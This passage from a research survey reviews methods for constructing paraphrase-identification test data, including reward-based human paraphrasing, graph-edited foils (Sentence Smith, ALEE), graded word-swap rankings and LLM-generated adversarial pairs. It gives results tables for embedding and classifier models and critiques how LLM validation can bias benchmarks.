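Here m is 1 if the sentences entail each other and 0 if they don't, and b is the BLEURT score. A correct paraphrase earns about half a cent at a BLEURT score of 0.5, 25 cents at 0 and 99 cents at −1. Writers could check the reward and revise a sentence before submitting it. One writer turned "So, can we please get out of here?" into "So is it okay if we please go?", which scores −0.064 and is worth about 34 cents.

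The writers made 5,007 attempts, of which 53.1% passed, and found a passing paraphrase for about three quarters of the 1,631 source sentences. Nighojkar and Licato also trained T5, a text-generating model, to maximise the same reward. Only 6.1% of its attempts passed on sentences from MRPC and 8.6% on sentences from Twitter. But it could make up to 50 attempts per sentence, so it found a passing paraphrase for 56% of the MRPC sentences and 85% of the Twitter sentences.

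Next they trained RoBERTa on paraphrases from Twitter, with and without the new pairs, and tested it on 1,261 of the human-written pairs. The table gives F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random or constant ones.

| Training data | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter paraphrases only | 0.218 | 74.3 |
| with human-written pairs | 0.440 | 80.9 |
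| with T5's pairs | 0.437 | 71.6 |
| with both | 0.525 | 81.6 |

The model trained only on Twitter had a lower F1 than always answering "same" would give, which is about 77.6. The human-written pairs improved MCC about as much as T5's pairs did and improved F1 more, although there were only 3,746 of them, compared with well over 100,000 from T5.

These results depend on the inference model, because its outputs are also the labels in the training and test data. It labeled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as paraphrases, but not a pair that differed in using "Fort Lauderdale" or "Fort Lauderdale, Florida", which most readers would take to mean the same. Some of RoBERTa's improvement may therefore come from learning how that model labels pairs. BLEURT also makes mistakes. It gave −0.871 to "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful.", a pair worth about 97 cents in payment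 even though the second sentence only adds two words and a spelling mistake.

The method covers far more wording than word swapping does, and it can start from almost any sentence. But its non-paraphrases are mostly failed attempts at paraphrase, such as "You're crying." and "I did not cry", which differ in several ways at once. When a model mislabels such a pair, it's unclear which difference the model missed.

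### Editing a graph of the sentence

*Sentence Smith*, by Li and colleagues, adds controlled foils to existing paraphrases. A parser turns a sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, the kind of graph used to find the TRUE pairs in PARAPHRASUS. A rule changes one part of the graph, a second program generates a sentence from the changed graph, and an inference model filters the generated sentences.

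In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the central concept is "bite". A link called ARG0 connects it to the snake, which does the biting, and a link called ARG1 connects it to the tiger. If a rule swaps the two animals, the program writes "The tiger bites the snake". The source also gives a real paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent".

| Compared with "The snake bites the tiger" | Meaning | Cosine of word counts |
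|---|---|---|
| "The tiger bites the snake" | different | 1.00 |
| "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" | same | 0.12 |

A model that compares words will choose the foil. Word swapping could have produced the same foil, but PAWS would not have included this paraphrase because its cosine is far below the minimum of 0.9.

Li and colleagues wrote five rules. The table applies four of them to the snake sentence. That sentence has no word with an obvious opposite, so the antonym example comes from a published foil.

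| Rule | Change to the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | marks a concept as negative | "The snake doesn't bite the tiger" |
| Role swap | exchanges two concepts | "The tiger bites the snake" |
| Deletion | removes an outer concept | "The snake bites" |
| Antonym | replaces a concept with its opposite | "earn more" becomes "earn less" |
| Broader term | replaces a concept with a more general one | "The snake bites the animal" |

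Four of these rules don't need two words of the same type, so they work on many sentences that word swapping cannot use. They also produce some changes missing from PAWS, such as an added "not".

The filter keeps a foil only if the inference model's confidence that it contradicts the source is above 90%. For "I'm happy that things are going so well", the filter kept the negation ("I'm happy things aren't going so well for me") and the antonym ("I'm happy things are stopping so well"). It discarded the deletion, "Happy things are going so well", because the model classified it as entailment with 96.2% confidence. The filter also discarded the foils made by swapping roles and by substituting a broader term.

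This filter conflicts with two of the rules. Deleting a detail or using a broader term usually gives a sentence that follows from the source, so a correct edit seldom contradicts the source. Each of these two rules produces only 5% to 10% of the final foils, and some of those are unusual. In one published example, the deletion rule removed "not", changing "The reason for the crash is not known" to "The reason for the crash was known", so the foil tests negation.

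Two annotators checked 100 foils made from PAWS paraphrases and 100 made from ChatGPT paraphrases. They judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases. The next table gives the range of their fluency judgments, compared with the source sentence.

| Source of the paraphrases | Worse | About the same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 34–41% | 30–33% | 26–36% |
| ChatGPT set | 42–45% | 35–37% | 18–23% |

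One annotator found the PAWS foils better more often than worse, which suggests that some PAWS sentences were awkward to begin with.

The annotators checked that the meaning had changed, but not whether the intended rule or an error in parsing or generation had changed it. In one foil the minister David Willetts becomes "David Blankts", and in another the Neon Museum becomes the "Neo Museum". A model could reject these foils because of the unfamiliar name, without detecting the intended edit. The graphs also leave out tense and some information about the scope of words like "every", so foils made by editing them can't easily test those distinctions.

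### The same edits on narrow and varied paraphrases

Li and colleagues made 1,737 foils from PAWS paraphrases and 11,456 from the ChatGPT set. They tested 29 embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. A model is correct when it places the source closer to the paraphrase than to the foil, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Foils from PAWS | Foils from ChatGPT set |
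|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
| SGPT-125M | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| komninos | 91.4 | 32.6 |
| Average of all 29 | 91.9 | 58.3 |

Komninos averages word vectors and ignores word order, yet it scored 91.4% on the PAWS foils. This is probably because PAWS paraphrases keep nearly all the words of the source, while the graph method often rewords other parts of the sentence along with its edit. The paraphrase then shares more words with the source than the foil does, so a model can succeed by counting shared words. ChatGPT's paraphrases share far fewer words with their sources, so counting shared words leads to the foil instead. Six of the 29 models scored below 50% with these paraphrases.

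The choice of paraphrases also changed the ranking. LaBSE was best on the PAWS foils but in the bottom half on the others. The annotators checked only the foils, so some of ChatGPT's paraphrases may be loose, such as one that changed "at least 3,000" bureaucrats to "over 3,000".

Li and colleagues break down the errors by type of edit and conclude that embedding models handle negation badly. But their five percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all errors rather than error rates, and they partly depend on how many foils each rule produced.

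| Rule | Share of foils, PAWS | Share of foils, ChatGPT set | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 39.5% | 36.5% | 29.2% |
| Role swap | 18.5% | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| Deletion | 9.7% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Antonym | 27.2% | 30.4% | 31.0% |
| Broader term | 5.0% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

It's unclear from the paper which set of foils the errors come from, but for either set, negation makes up a smaller share of the errors than of the foils, and role swaps make up a larger share. So negation seems to have been among the easier edits, and swapping who did what to whom, the change closest to PAWS, among the harder ones.

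*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Sentence Smith, supports this reading. It applies four of the five rules, all except deletion, to English sentences that have translations in other languages. A model has to place a translation closer to the original English sentence than to the edited one. Across three collections covering more than 275 languages, negation was consistently the easiest edit, while role swaps, antonyms and broader terms were about equally hard.

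Comparing across languages removes much of the word overlap between the translation and both candidates, and it extends the test to languages without a parser. The filter is also more suitable because it no longer requires a foil to contradict its source. It rejects a foil only if the inference model finds entailment in both directions or is more than 80% confident of entailment in either one. The researchers inspected 200 pairs from each collection and judged 99% to 100% of them valid and 96% to 98% grammatical.

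Grammatical foils can still be nonsense. In one role swap, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies became one about "the effects that the tide looks at". Michail and colleagues count it as valid because its meaning has changed, but a model could reject it just for being odd. Running the unedited graphs through the same generator would show how much of a model's success comes from this oddness. The edits are also English ones, so the test covers only distinctions that English expresses.

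### Ranking several degrees of difference

In *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, Peng and colleagues tested how well models rank candidates, as search engines must, using graded series of foils made from PAWS paraphrases. To make each series, they grouped the words of one sentence by grammatical type, picked three groups at random, and swapped two words or names in each group in turn.

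One sentence says that Bhagat Beni has also said that Guru Arjan Dev attained enlightenment only through the Holy Word. The first swap exchanges the two men's names, the second exchanges "also" and "only", and the third exchanges "enlightenment" and "Word". A model should rank the real paraphrase as most similar to the unswapped sentence, followed by the versions with one, two and three swaps.

Peng and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on QQP and PAWS, and several sentence encoders, which compare vectors. Because the swapped versions keep every word, the researchers also ran the test with the real paraphrase translated into German and back. This lowered its word overlap in the Quora part from 95% to 60%. The table shows how often four of the models ranked the real paraphrase first. Guessing would do so 25% of the time.

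| Model | Wikipedia part | Quora part | Quora part, back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 77.6 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 42.0 | 71.4 | 31.8 |
| SBERT (DistilRoBERTa) | 28.4 | 66.7 | 4.8 |

The encoders relied heavily on shared words. The fine-tuned models did much better, but they had trained on PAWS, where most foils are also swaps. The Quora results are rough because only 63 paraphrases had enough words to swap.

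The ranking lets researchers see whether a model's score falls as the meaning changes more, which a single swap can't show. However, it assumes that every extra swap moves the meaning further from the original. Two swaps can cancel out, as in the flights example, and a model that recognised this would lose points. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that three swaps sometimes make a grammatical sentence with a strange meaning, and a model could use that strangeness as a clue.

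They had earlier used the language model GPT-2 to add words to one sentence of a paraphrase pair. For example, a sentence about where a man was born gained the information that he grew up in Baltimore. BERT and RoBERTa recognised nearly all the original paraphrases, but after GPT-2 added five words, they usually still labelled the pair a paraphrase even though the meanings now differed. Their accuracy improved substantially only after GPT-2 added at least 20 words. This fits the possibility, raised by XLM-R's errors on PARAPHRASUS, that PAWS-trained models label a pair a paraphrase unless they detect a swap.

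### Pairs written by language models

Many newer datasets are built by prompting a language model instead of applying rules. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) used language models to write 18,928 sentences that look like a correct translation but mean something else. An embedding model must rank the true translation above four of these sentences. This approach is cheap and needs neither a parser nor a fixed list of edits, but researchers have less control over what changes.

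Language models asked to change a sentence's meaning sometimes write a near-paraphrase instead. To train a multilingual embedding model, *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to write up to five foils per sentence, which were meant to look similar but differ in meaning. One foil for "Tonight will be long" is "Tonight will not be short". Another changes getting two people "wrong" to not getting them "right". A model trained on such examples learns to separate sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

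The instructions can be hard to follow. In an experiment on summaries, Rizwan and colleagues asked a model to reuse a document's names and distinctive phrases without revealing its topic, but names often reveal the topic.

Automatic checks catch only some of these problems. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) had three language models make small label-changing edits in six languages. It automatically measured whether the label changed, how predictable the text was and how similar it remained to the original. Copying the source, mishandling negation, inconsistency and mixing languages were still common errors.

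Language models also leave a recognisable style that can become an artefact. The mathematics benchmark that Habibullah and colleagues studied kept a rewritten problem only if two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, both judged it equivalent to the original. Training on pairs made with the benchmark's own prompt gave a 45-point advantage over training on algebra-checked pairs. To find out why, the researchers kept the algebra-checked near-misses but used rewordings that a language model wrote from two unrelated prompts. These recovered 30 and 22 of the 45 points, while back-translated rewordings recovered fewer than two. Much of the advantage therefore came from training on text written by a language model, whichever prompt produced it.

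Using language models as the only judges creates another bias. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be more acceptable than the other. They used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then judged the same pairs.

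When choosing between the two English sentences, each of the three models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer most people did not support, while a single person found 47%. When most labels are correct, a judge can reach high agreement and still miss most of the wrong ones.

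The models used as filters also rejected good pairs, and these tended to be harder. Tang and Qu's main filter used Gemini's ratings of single sentences. Among pairs that people supported, those it flagged were 18.9 points harder for ten open language models than those it accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random, but barely changed their ranking. Tang and Qu found a similar gap of 13.4 points in Dutch, following a plan fixed in advance.

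Their study concerns grammar, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for paraphrases. But the inference models that filter the graph-based foils could cause the same problem by discarding foils whose difference they fail to detect. Li and colleagues' result with a second filter is slight evidence of this. When they kept foils that the inference model rated as neutral with only 50% to 80% confidence, the best embedding model's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.6%. Some of those foils may be harder because they are close to paraphrases, though. Only human judgments of the foils each filter removes could separate the two explanations.
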